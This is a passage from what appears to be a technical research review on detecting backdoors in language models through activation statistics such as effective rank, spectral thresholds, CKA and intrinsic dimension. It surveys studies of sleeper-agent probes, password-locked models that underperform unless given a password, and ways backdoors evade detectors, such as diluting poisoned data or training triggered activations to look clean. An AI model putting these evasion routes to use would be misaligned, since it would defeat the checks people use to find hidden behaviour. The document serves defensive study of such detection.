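The top share is at least M / (M + R). If M is nine times R, the top share is therefore at least 0.9, regardless of the directions of the other rows. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in Llama 3 8B by removing the contribution that makes the first token's activation so long. The matrix entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02 bits.

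A planted signal of that size would have the same effect. But a backdoor needs only enough signal to change the output, and it may work through parts the model already has. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ranked the attention heads in three sizes of Gaperon by their contribution to a trigger's effect, then by their contribution to continuing an ordinary French or German passage. Three to six of the top ten heads appeared in both rankings, where chance would give almost none. They conclude that detectors of abnormal activations can miss backdoors planted in pre-training, though they leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts in the same way.

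Triggered prompts can be distinguished from ordinary ones despite the shared heads. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, on the same models. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best feature perfectly separated prompts with the French trigger from translation requests and general text when about 1% of the autoencoder's training data contained triggers. It did nearly as well when about 0.02% did. A feature active only on triggered prompts adds nothing to the spread of activations on other text, however strong it is.

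### The mixture calculation

How much a trigger changes the spectrum depends on how many of the checker's prompts contain it. Suppose that the trigger displaces an activation by a fixed vector δ without otherwise changing the spread, and that a fraction p of the prompts are triggered. The overall mean moves by pδ. Relative to the new mean, the untriggered group is displaced by −pδ and the triggered group by (1 − p)δ. Weighting the squares of these displacements by the size of each group gives

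(1 − p)p² + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

The covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues are the variances along the main directions of the cloud, is therefore

Σ_mixed = Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ

The matrix δδᵀ has rank one, so the trigger adds variance p(1 − p)|δ|² along δ and none perpendicular to it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) derives the same term for image classifiers trained on poisoned data.

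For example, suppose the clean activations have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions and |δ|² is 100, so the trigger moves an activation by ten standard deviations. When half the prompts contain the trigger, the added variance is 25. One eigenvalue is then 26 and the other 99 are 1, for a total of 125. The largest eigenvalue's share of the total is 0.208, and each of the others has a share of 0.008. The entropy is 0.327 + 3.824 = 4.151, and the effective rank is exp(4.151), or about 63.5.

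| Prompts with the trigger | Added variance | Top share | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.010 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.011 | 99.995 | 99.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 0.092 | 88.2 | 59.7 |
| Half | 25 | 0.208 | 63.5 | 20.2 |
| All | 0 | 0.010 | 100 | 100 |

When one prompt in ten contains the trigger, the participation ratio falls by 40%, while the effective rank falls by only 12%. At one in a thousand, neither changes noticeably. In the last row, every prompt contains the trigger, so the whole cloud of representations moves together and its centred shape does not change. A checker who guessed the right trigger and added it to every prompt would therefore see no change in a centred measure.

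Intrinsic dimension should barely change even when half the prompts are triggered. In the example, two activations from the same group are typically about 14 units apart (the square root of 200), and two from different groups are about 17 apart (the square root of 300). So nearly every activation's two nearest neighbours come from its own group, and their distances do not depend on δ.

Tran and colleagues also show that the added direction is large enough to pick out individual poisoned examples if |δ|² ≥ 6σ²/p, where no direction within either group has a variance above σ². The trigger in the example, with |δ|² = 100, meets this condition when 10% of the examples are poisoned (the bound is 60) but not when 1% are (the bound is 600). In one of their experiments, adding mislabelled planes to a set of bird images raised the top singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. They argue that training tends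 to enlarge δ, because a trigger that determines the label is a very useful feature for a classifier. However, their method requires the poisoned training set, which provides triggered examples to run through the model, and someone who downloads a finished model usually has no such examples.

### What remains on ordinary text

With no triggered prompts, p is zero, so the added term is also zero, however large δ is. Some triggers, such as the word "pls" in the benchmark of Hughes and colleagues, occasionally appear in ordinary text, but the table shows that one such prompt in a thousand would have little effect. Anything a global statistic detects on clean prompts must come from side effects of the training, which are changes in how the model handles text without the trigger.

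Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, work out how large such side effects should be when a fraction ε of the training data is poisoned. At the clean solution the loss on clean data is at the bottom of a bowl, so its gradient is zero. Poison adds a small gradient proportional to ε, and the weights move until the curvature of the bowl balances it:

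θ_ε − θ_0 ≈ −εH⁻¹g

Here θ_0 and θ_ε are the weights without and with poison, H is the curvature, and g is the difference between the gradients on poisoned and clean data. The weights move in proportion to ε, but the clean loss rises in proportion to ε² because it is at its minimum at θ_0. If the poison rate ε is ten times lower, the weights move a tenth as far and the clean loss rises a hundredth as much.

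This gives some reason to prefer a global statistic to an ordinary performance test. The clean solution minimises the loss, but there is no reason to expect it to minimise or maximise effective rank as well. Effective rank should therefore shift in proportion to ε, and this shift should shrink more slowly than the change in loss as the poison gets rarer. However, because of the factor H⁻¹ in the same formula, the weights move most easily in directions where the clean loss is flattest. Some of those directions may hardly affect the activations on clean text, so a global statistic might miss the change too.

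The square law is only a guide. When Halder and colleagues pre-trained models on randomly corrupted text, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose as a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They attribute this to heavy-tailed data, which violate the smoothness assumption behind the square law. But they corrupted a larger share of the data than a backdoor attacker would, and planted no trigger. Researchers have also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can detect certain specially constructed backdoors.

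### How large a direction must be to stand out

The table gives exact variances, but a checker has to estimate them from a limited number of prompts. Suppose that activations have D coordinates with the same true variance in every direction, and that the checker uses N prompts. By chance, some directions will appear to have more variance than others, and for large D and N the top eigenvalue of the estimated covariance matrix approaches (1 + √(D/N))² times the true variance. With D = 4,096 and N = 1,000, that factor is about 9.1, so a model with nothing planted in it would still appear to have a direction with about nine times the background variance.

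This noise can hide a real extra direction. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found a sharp threshold. The direction separates the top sample eigenvalue from the rest only if its added variance exceeds √(D/N) times the background variance. Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as coordinates. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved the threshold for real-valued data, for non-Gaussian data, and for more coordinates than samples, as is usual with language models.

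For 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 prompts, the threshold is √4.096, or about 2.02. An added variance of 1 is below this threshold, so by Baik and Silverstein's formula the top sample eigenvalue stays at 9.1. An added variance of 3 raises it only to about 9.5, and 25 raises it to about 30. The formula works well at realistic sizes. In their simulation with 2,000 coordinates and 1,000 samples, a direction with four times the background variance gave a top eigenvalue of 6.40, close to the predicted 6.67.

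Together, this threshold and the mixture formula give the number of triggered prompts a checker would need. If |δ|² is 100 times the background variance, p(1 − p) has to exceed 0.0202, which takes about 21 triggered prompts in 1,000. If only one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, |δ|² has to be about 2,000 times the background variance, a displacement of 45 standard deviations. Running more prompts helps slowly, because N has to quadruple to halve the threshold. To detect a trigger with |δ|² at 100 times the background variance when it appears in one prompt in 1,000, the checker would need to run about 410,000 prompts.

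A statistic that uses the whole spectrum can do slightly better than the top eigenvalue. *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2013) shows that below the threshold the top eigenvalue is no better than guessing, while all the eigenvalues together still carry some information. It also derives the best performance any test based on normalised eigenvalues can achieve, and this limit applies to effective rank, participation ratio and matrix entropy. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best possible test detects a direction at half the threshold about 6.6% of the time, and one at 90% of the threshold about 16% of the time. These limits apply to a model judged alone, because comparing it with a reference model on the same prompts cancels much of the sampling noise.

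### Real activations have an uneven background

All these thresholds assume that background variance is the same in every direction, but in real activations it is very uneven. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that the top share exceeds 0.9 in the middle layers of many models when each token has its own row. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) describes the variances inside the feed-forward layers of language models with a power law, where the k-th largest variance is proportional to k^(−a). When a exceeds about 1.2, fewer than a tenth of the directions hold 80% of the variance.

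A threshold still exists in such cases, but it has a different value. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves that the critical size of an added direction depends on the full distribution of the background's singular values. *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model* (Bai and Yao, 2008) extends the theory to uneven backgrounds. The figure of 2.02 is therefore useful for judging orders of magnitude, but a checker could not use it as a test on a real model.

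An uneven background can also make a trigger raise the effective rank instead of lowering it. If the first of the 100 directions in the earlier example has a variance of 891, it holds 90% of the total variance and the effective rank is only 2.19. Adding the same trigger to half the prompts, with δ along one of the weak directions, raises that direction's variance from 1 to 26. The top share then falls from 0.90 to 0.88 and the effective rank rises to 2.40. If δ points along the dominant direction instead, the top share rises slightly and the effective rank falls to 2.16. Both changes are small compared with the even background, where the same trigger cut the effective rank by more than a third. A detector that flags only models with unusually low effective rank would miss the first case.

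### Changes that leave the measures the same

Global statistics cannot detect some changes to a model, however large those changes are. Roy and Vetterli proved that rotation and uniform rescaling do not change effective rank. These transformations also leave the other spectral measures unchanged, as well as intrinsic dimension, because rotation preserves all distances and rescaling multiplies a point's first and second neighbour distances by the same factor. The measures also do not depend on which prompt produced which activation. If training exactly swapped the activations for harmful and harmless requests, the model might behave very differently while its cloud of activations kept the same shape.

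Like the centred spectral measures, intrinsic dimension misses a fixed vector added to every activation, because the distances between activations stay the same. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject seems to cause a similar change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on 10,000 unrelated texts. It averaged the difference in activations at each of the first few tokens, and found that adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text made the output resemble its fine-tuning data. The average does not show how much the difference varied between texts, so the shape of the activations may also have changed. But centring the activations before computing effective rank removes this average difference.

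*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) tracks both centred effective rank and pairwise cosines to distinguish a real loss of dimensions from a change of scale. Using both would also help a checker here, because the cosines can detect the fixed shift that the centred effective rank misses.

Removing a direction altogether may also change these measures very little. If 100 directions have equal variance and an edit deletes one of them, the effective rank falls only from 100 to 99. Abliteration is roughly this kind of edit, and the direction it removes may have much less than an equal share of the variance on ordinary prompts. The effect depends on how much variance the direction held, so deleting the dominant direction in the uneven example would raise the effective rank from 2.19 to 99.

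### Predictions for the experiments

The signal should be strong on triggered inputs. A centred spectral measure should move furthest from its clean value when about half the inputs in a batch contain the trigger, and return towards that value as the proportion approaches one. An experimenter who knows the trigger can check this by varying the proportion. A large shift in a mixed batch would confirm that triggered inputs have unusual representations inside the model, but it would not be evidence about batches without triggers.

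The shift should be small on ordinary text, and its sign should differ between models because the sign depends on the background. If, on clean prompts, backdoored models differ clearly from harmless fine-tunes, the training must have changed much more than the planted behaviour required.

Crude or heavy fine-tuning should produce that kind of excess, and the results of Minder and colleagues suggest the same. Training on fewer examples weakened the traces they found, and so did mixing unrelated text into the training data, even at one part in eleven. With equal amounts of unrelated and narrow data, an AI agent given the traces could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor harder to see by diluting the data, although in one small Llama model this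 also weakened the behaviour the researchers were trying to instil. A clumsy but innocent fine-tune on a single subject could shift the same statistics more than a carefully made backdoor would.

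## How much the measures vary in ordinary models

Harmless models differ from their originals and from one another because of instruction training, pre-training settings or compression to save memory. The choice of test prompts also adds variation.

### Base and fine-tuned versions of the same model

The most direct baseline comes from Zhao and colleagues, who compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The tuned versions had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Most other open model families either release no such version or add training on human preferences, which would have mixed the effects of two kinds of training.

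The prompts came from seven test collections: exam questions (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K), Wikipedia text (WikiText), instructions (IFEval), programming (HumanEval), conversation (MT-Bench) and toxic language (ToxiGen). For measures with one row per token, Zhao and colleagues took 100 texts from each of the first four. For measures with one averaged row per prompt, they report using 1,000 prompts from every collection. HumanEval has only 164 problems and MT-Bench only 80 questions, so their samples must have been smaller, which lowers the maximum possible effective rank.

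Zhao and colleagues computed effective rank and related measures separately for the base and tuned versions of each model, and the two versions' curves were almost the same across all layers. Effective rank levels off in the middle layers and drops sharply in roughly the last fifth. In OLMo 2 13B, their rescaled measure of effective rank is about 0.05 in the middle layers and below 0.01 near the output. Effective rank can therefore differ at least fivefold between two layers of one model, much more than it differs between versions at the same layer. The paper shows the gap between versions only as curves, so its results don't provide a threshold for an alarm.

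Measures that compare the two versions prompt by prompt did show differences. In OLMo 2 32B, a similarity score stays above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then falls to about 0.94 at the last layer. The mean shift, the distance between the two versions' average activations, stays below 1 in most layers and exceeds 12 at the end. Zhao and colleagues report this shift for the 32B model but give a layer count of 40, which fits the 13B model better. They also do not divide the shift by the length of the activations, so part of the rise may reflect longer activations near the output.

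### Centred kernel alignment

The similarity score is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model, the checker centres the activations and computes their Gram matrix, a table whose entry for a pair of prompts is large when the model represents the two similarly. With K_b for the base model's table and K_s for the fine-tuned model's,

CKA = Σ K_b K_s / √(Σ K_b² · Σ K_s²)

Each sum adds the products of matching entries over the whole table. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is treated as one long vector. It is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when the vectors are orthogonal.

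A four-prompt example shows how a summary statistic computed from one model alone can stay the same while the activations of individual prompts change. Suppose that the base model gives prompts A, B, C and D the activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and that fine-tuning swaps B and C. The set of four points is the same, but the nearest neighbour of A changes from B to C. CKA detects the swap because it compares the two models' tables of dot products between prompts' activations. The products of matching entries sum to 128 and the squares in each table sum to 272, so CKA is 128/272, or 0.47.

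| Change to the four activations | Effective rank (centred) | CKA | Average cosine with the original | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C swap places | 1.65 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole cloud makes a quarter turn | 1.65 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every horizontal coordinate rises by 10 | 1.65 | 1 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Every horizontal coordinate doubles | 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

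In the opposite case, shown in the last row, effective rank falls by about a quarter but CKA barely changes, because the dominant direction accounts for most of both tables. A model's own spectrum can therefore change substantially even when CKA is 0.98.

*GRRR* (2026) examined 29 steps of post-training, the training that follows pre-training, and found that the singular values of the weight matrices hardly changed, even when the models behaved differently. Training mainly moved strength from some directions to others. Stable rank is one divided by the top direction's share. In one case, the update had a stable rank of 382, but only 1.3% of that carried over to the tuned weights.

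### Large changes and important layers

If the last layers change most, a checker might expect to find a new behaviour there. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned each model to classify sentiment, answer questions or translate, with two datasets per task.

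The researchers scored the connections between a model's components to find the parts that mattered. Each score estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the signal along one connection came from a corrupted prompt, such as a film review with its emotional words masked. The score multiplies the change in the signal by the answer's sensitivity to it. As a check, the researchers corrupted the 400 highest-scoring connections directly, which reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections.

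The activations changed most in about the last tenth of the layers, where CKA fell to roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that changed most. Li, Sen and colleagues describe the link between size of change and importance as weak, but they give no coefficient, and their main comparison uses changes in attention patterns instead of CKA. Their scores also cover everything the tuned model uses for the task, including abilities it had before fine-tuning.

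Two experiments by Zhao and colleagues give no sign that the most altered layers contribute most to performance. When they trained adapters in only one of the inner fifths of OLMo 2 7B's layers, the model solved 37.5% of the school maths problems, compared with 28% with adapters in every layer. In the 1B model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. They also replaced blocks of the 13B base model's layers with the tuned versions. On exam questions, replacing the last fifth lowered accuracy by 0.002 and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003, though both effects are tiny.

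A large shift near the output is therefore weak evidence of a new behaviour. A CKA of 0.8 there would be normal after harmless fine-tuning, so harmful fine-tuning would have to cause a larger shift to stand out. The middle layers may be more useful, because ordinary fine-tuning changes them least and the backdoor that Kulumba and colleagues traced passes its signal through them. Each layer needs its own threshold, since a shift that would be normal at the last layer could be suspicious at layer 10.

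### Dependence on the text

Intrinsic dimension in ordinary models is low compared with the number of coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions between 5 and 38 in models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Some of the variation in intrinsic dimension comes from the input text.

*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2026) measured the dimension of each text separately, with one row per token. Its main estimator uses the component bars from persistent homology. The total length of these bars grows in proportion to n^((d−1)/d), where n is the number of points and d is the dimension. On a line (d = 1), the total stops growing. For example, the finite bars for the points 0, 1, 3 and 7 add up to 7, and adding points between them doesn't change the total. On a flat sheet (d = 2), four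 times as many points double the total.

In the small model Gemma-2-2B, the average dimension was 7.5 to 8 for scientific and medical texts, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for opinion and fiction. The genres ranked in almost the same order in two other models. The average also varied with reading level, from 9.5 for elementary texts to about 12.5 for advanced ones. When Pedashenko and colleagues ran human-written texts through six Qwen3 models, the median rose only from 9.43 at 0.6 billion parameters to 10.45 at 32 billion. Switching from scientific texts to fiction can therefore change the estimate more than a fiftyfold increase in model size.

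Small changes to spelling also had large effects. Shuffling the inner letters of every word raised the median from 8.69 to 11.17 in Gemma but left it at about 9.1 in RoBERTa, an older model of a different type. Replacing a fifth of the letters with lookalike characters raised it to 9.47 in Gemma and lowered it to 7.91 in RoBERTa. Pedashenko and colleagues excluded texts under 150 tokens, for which the estimates were unstable.

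These figures describe the tokens within a text, so they don't predict the dimension of a cloud with one point per prompt. But they show that a checker must keep the prompt set the same, including its genres, lengths and formatting. Measuring a base model on encyclopedia articles and a suspect model on forum posts could produce a difference of a whole dimension even if the models were identical. A normal range published for one prompt set would also be misleading for another. Even with fixed prompts, the same quirk of the text may have opposite effects on two different models, as it did on Gemma and RoBERTa.

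### Pre-training settings and preference training

A model judged on its own may look unusual because of how its developers pre-trained it. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with 4 million to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They varied the amount of text, the learning rate, the batch size (how much text each update uses) and the weight decay (shrinking the weights towards zero during training). They measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

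Small batches and weak weight decay both lowered this effective rank. Among the 28-million-parameter models, some with almost the same loss had effective ranks as far apart as 40% and 80% of the maximum. An alarm based on this matrix would therefore respond to a developer's choice of batch size. The effective rank of the last layer's activations varied much less, which makes activations a better basis for judging a model without a comparison, at least at this scale. Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing such measures only between models trained in matched settings, which a checker can't arrange for a model whose training history is unknown.

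Post-training can move effective rank in either direction. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, through three stages. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, and again during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. It then fell during reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can verify. These results come from a single training pipeline, and the values appear only in a graph. The same study found larger swings during pre-training, including a phase in which effective rank grew two- to threefold before it shrank again.

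Differences in measurement could explain why Li, Agrawal and colleagues found a rise during supervised fine-tuning while Zhao and colleagues found matching curves. Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured the last token's activation at the last layer. Zhao and colleagues averaged over tokens and plotted every layer on one scale, which would make a modest change at the last layer hard to see. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning moved internal structures farther from the base model than reinforcement learning did, and that DPO may preserve more of them. The normal range for a chat model therefore depends on which training stages it has been through, and neither a rise nor a fall is suspicious in itself.

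### Random seeds

Comparing two training runs that differ only in their random seed would show how much the measures vary by chance. Researchers have measured how much adapter weights vary with the seed, but similar figures for the effective rank or intrinsic dimension of language models are hard to find.

The closest studies did not directly measure how much these statistics vary between ordinary models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions converged early in training and then diverged. They converged again later in larger models, but not in smaller ones. The activations of small models may therefore also vary more between seeds, although models with similar predictions can have differently shaped clouds of activations.

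*Regularize or Localize* (2026) reports that a penalty added during pre-training lowered anisotropy, defined as average cosine, by 38.0 ± 5.8% across three pairs of runs with matched seeds. The ±5.8 measures how much the penalty's effect varied, and is little help in estimating how much two ordinary runs differ. Zhao and colleagues report a check with different seeds in which the differences between base and tuned models were statistically significant, but they give no spread. Their main comparison used published checkpoints, each from a single training run. Without knowing how much effective rank varies between seeds, a checker can't tell whether a 2% change is unusual.

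### Quantisation

Many models that people download are quantised, meaning that their weights are rounded to fewer bits to save memory. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tested how this affects correlation dimension, a measure related to intrinsic dimension that depends on how quickly the number of pairs of points within a given distance grows as that distance increases. On 60 long articles, two methods of rounding a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16 bits to 4 changed the estimate by 0.14 on average. The mean over all articles rose only from 5.86 to 5.90 with one method and 5.93 with the other. These changes are much smaller than the differences between genres that Pedashenko and colleagues found, though with a different estimator.

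Paired measures give less consistent results. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) used CKA to compare quantised models with their 16-bit originals, and found that the layer-by-layer structure survived at 4 bits but disappeared at 2 bits. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found large changes even at 8 bits, a milder compression. The cosine distances between emotions before and after rounding correlated at only 0.527 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.215 in Mistral 7B. The study calls this a pilot, with two models and two levels of precision. The results may differ because distances between a few related concepts depend on weak directions, which rounding can disturb without much effect on CKA.

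None of these experiments tested effective rank or the two-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension, so how quantisation normally affects those measures remains uncertain. Quantising the reference model with the same method and number of bits as the suspect model would help the checker avoid mistaking the effect of rounding for tampering.

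## Experiments on the activations of backdoored models

In 2018, Tran, Li and Mądry used activation spectra to clean the training data of image classifiers. They ran the training images through a poisoned classifier, found the direction in which the activations for each label varied most, and discarded the images furthest along it. The method is for inspecting a data set, not a finished model. In most later experiments on language models, as in this one, the experimenter already has the triggered inputs.

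### Reading a sleeper agent before it answers

Anthropic's 2024 probes use only activations from the prompt, so they detect that the model is about to misbehave before it writes any code. The question used to build a probe did not have to concern safety. A pair of answers about being a helpful AI gave an AUROC of 0.993, and pairs on unrelated subjects in which one answer was obviously false reached up to 0.987. Questions without a clear answer did much worse. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor, but the best scored 0.953. If the two groups of prompts were normally distributed with equal spread along that direction, their averages would be about 2.4 standard deviations apart. The trigger must have moved the activations a long way. But finding the best of the 1,000 directions requires labelled examples of triggered prompts.

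The researchers also measured the ratio of the variance between triggered and untriggered coding prompts to the variance within each group. The ratio was small in the early layers, peaked about 45% of the way through the network and then declined. At the peak, the difference between the two groups was the main direction of variation in the coding activations, as the mixture calculation predicts for a batch that contains both kinds of prompt. The same trigger never led to bad behaviour on questions unrelated to code, and it hardly separated them along that direction, so the direction seems to track what the model is about to do and not just the year in the prompt.

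*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested several detectors that look for unusual activations. All exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 on a simple trigger once the model had learned the backdoor well, but they performed worse on a trigger that depended on a short biography of the user. The paper also cites earlier work in which attackers defeated such detectors by penalizing the model during training when its triggered and clean activations were easy to tell apart.

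### Clouds of activations from a password-locked model

Most of the evidence in the persistent-homology study by Fay and colleagues (ICLR 2026) concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. They tested this on six models without backdoors, ranging from 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their backdoor experiment covers only Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and most of its results are in the appendix.

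The backdoor was a password lock. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 3,347 questions modelled on a test of hazardous knowledge, and removed those that the original models could not answer. They then trained a LoRA adapter on two versions of each remaining question, one with a password and the right answer, and one with no password and a wrong answer. The resulting model underperforms unless it is given the password. Unlike most backdoored models, it is deceptive when the trigger is absent rather than when it is present.

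Fay and colleagues took 64 samples from locked prompts and 64 from unlocked ones at each of five layers. Each sample contained 4,096 last-token activations. They reduced the barcode of each sample to 41 summary numbers and dropped those that largely duplicated others. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell locked samples from unlocked ones. It classified new samples perfectly in Mistral and performed comparably in Llama.

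The study found that prompt injection has a fairly consistent effect, which it calls "topological compression". On injected prompts, points join into components at larger distances, and the cloud has fewer loops, which are larger and last longer. The last layers of two models were exceptions, and the number of loops followed no clear trend in the largest model.

The password lock produced different patterns in the two models. The table shows the average for unlocked prompts minus the average for locked prompts.

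| Layer | Llama 3 8B: distance at which loops form | Llama 3 8B: number of loops | Mistral 7B: distance at which loops form | Mistral 7B: number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | +3 | −0.01 | +27 |
| 8 | −0.34 | +28 | −0.19 | +14 |
| 16 | −0.05 | +135 | +0.04 | +11 |
| 24 | −0.12 | +62 | +0.67 | 0 |
| 32 | −0.98 | +28 | +14.65 | +9 |

At every layer of Llama, loops form at larger distances on locked prompts than on unlocked ones, so the locked state resembles an attack. In Mistral this is true only of the first two layers in the table. At the last layer, loops form at distances 14.6 units larger on unlocked prompts. Prompt injection also increased this distance at that layer, by 14.7 units, so a checker who had learned from prompt injection to treat larger distances as a warning would flag the unlocked state, in which the model answers correctly. The change at Mistral's last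 layer may also partly reflect a change of scale, because the number of loops changed by only 9, compared with 166 under prompt injection, even though the distances shifted by about the same amount.

The perfect classification is weaker evidence than it appears. Averages over batches of 4,096 activations have little random error, so even a slight but consistent difference would separate the batches. Assembling such a batch also requires knowing which prompts contain the password, so the experiment does not test an unknown model.

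Fay and colleagues also do not explain how they drew 4,096 activations at a time from a held-out part of 3,347 questions. If they sampled with replacement, each sample would contain more than 70% of the available questions, and the training and test samples would share most of their prompts. They do not report running the original models with and without the password, a type of control that Anthropic included, so some of the difference could come from the extra words in the prompt.

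Simpler methods did well on the prompt-injection task. In Mistral, a linear discriminant, which looks for the single direction that best separates two groups, classified activations with 99.5% accuracy at layer 1 and 100% at the other four layers. Two other linear methods scored 87% to 89% at layer 1 but were almost perfect from layer 8 onward. These methods classified one prompt at a time, which is harder than classifying a batch. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes separate the groups well, and offer homology mainly as a way to describe how the groups differ. They give no linear baselines for the password lock.

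A second measure in the study is closer to the global statistics. It takes a point's 30 nearest neighbours and divides the variance outside their top direction by the variance along it. If p_1 is the share of variance along the top direction, the ratio is (1 − p_1)/p_1, so it falls as local anisotropy rises. In the early layers, injected prompts had a lower ratio than clean ones. Around the middle of the network, their ratio was higher than that of clean prompts if the model obeyed or ignored the hidden instructions, and lower if it refused them. The researchers chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and injected prompts, so the effect would probably be smaller on new data. They did not report this measure for the password lock.

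### Triggered prompts that resemble ordinary ones

Unusual inputs can have ordinary activations. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined a version of Llama-2-7B-chat with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests. At layer 1, harmful prompts had similar activations with and without the trigger, and both groups were far from harmless prompts. By layer 31, harmful prompts with the trigger were closer to harmless prompts than to harmful prompts without it. This makes sense if late activations mainly reflect the coming answer, because the model is about to comply with both the triggered prompts and the harmless ones. A detector based only on the activations of harmless prompts could miss these triggered prompts.

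Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, report a similar result for a different task. They trained three multilingual models to label neutral text as toxic when it contained the rare token "cf". In Gemma 7B, poisoning only the Spanish data made the trigger work on every German test example. Yet the embeddings of texts with the trigger stayed close to those of the same texts without it, and a tool for tracing information through the network showed information bypassing the trigger token.

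A probe can sometimes distinguish triggered from clean activations even when they are close together. If a trigger always shifts activations by the same small amount in the same direction, a probe along that direction can separate the two groups even when activations vary far more from text to text. Effective rank is less sensitive to this shift because it depends on how much variance the shift adds to the full set of activations.

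In Gaperon-8B, the French trigger's signal passes through middle layers where a language classifier labels the text as English. Kulumba and colleagues trained the classifier on 30 pairs of English and French sentences, and it recognised ordinary French at every layer. To check that the trigger's signal was present where the classifier missed it, they replaced the last token's activation, one layer at a time, with the activation from a run without the trigger words. This removed about 95% of the trigger's effect whichever layer they chose. From layer 28 onward, changing the activations at the other eight trigger tokens made little difference.

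The variance that a trigger adds to a mixed batch does not depend on the trigger's direction, so a spectral measure could in principle detect a signal that a language classifier misses. But the checker would have to use last-token activations, because averaging over 50 tokens would cut the added variance to 1/2,500. Averaging also reduces the background variance, but usually by much less, because the tokens in a text have a lot in common.

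These results come from one trigger in one model, and backdoors with other aims may work differently. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found that backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests were harder to suppress than other kinds. The paper suggests that these backdoors may reuse the model's ordinary refusal mechanism. If so, a detector would also have fewer distinctive signs to find.

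### Backdoored models compared with clean fine-tunes

ToxScreen comes closer to testing whether a finished model looks unusual. For every configuration in the benchmark, Hughes and colleagues trained a control model on the same kinds of data without the poisoned examples. They started from six models ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.3-70B, and gave each model one of four hidden behaviours: dropping refusals, turning negative, labelling harmful prompts as safe, or disparaging one famous person. For most models, they poisoned 10% of the training examples.

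One of their measurements, the length of the refusal direction, resembles a global statistic and can be taken without the trigger. The refusal direction is usually the difference between a model's average activation on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones, so its length at each layer is the distance between those averages. In the post that accompanies the benchmark, Hughes and colleagues plotted this length for a clean fine-tune and four backdoored variants of each model. In most cases the curves almost coincided. The curves for the backdoored variants of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B were slightly lower in the middle layers, but the researchers considered the gap too small to use for detection.

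This result is discouraging because two of the four variants had learned to drop their refusals when triggered, so if any simple measurement on untriggered prompts were to change, the length of the refusal direction would be a good candidate. The test is still narrow, because the length would stay the same if training only rotated the direction, and it does not depend on how the activations spread around the two averages.

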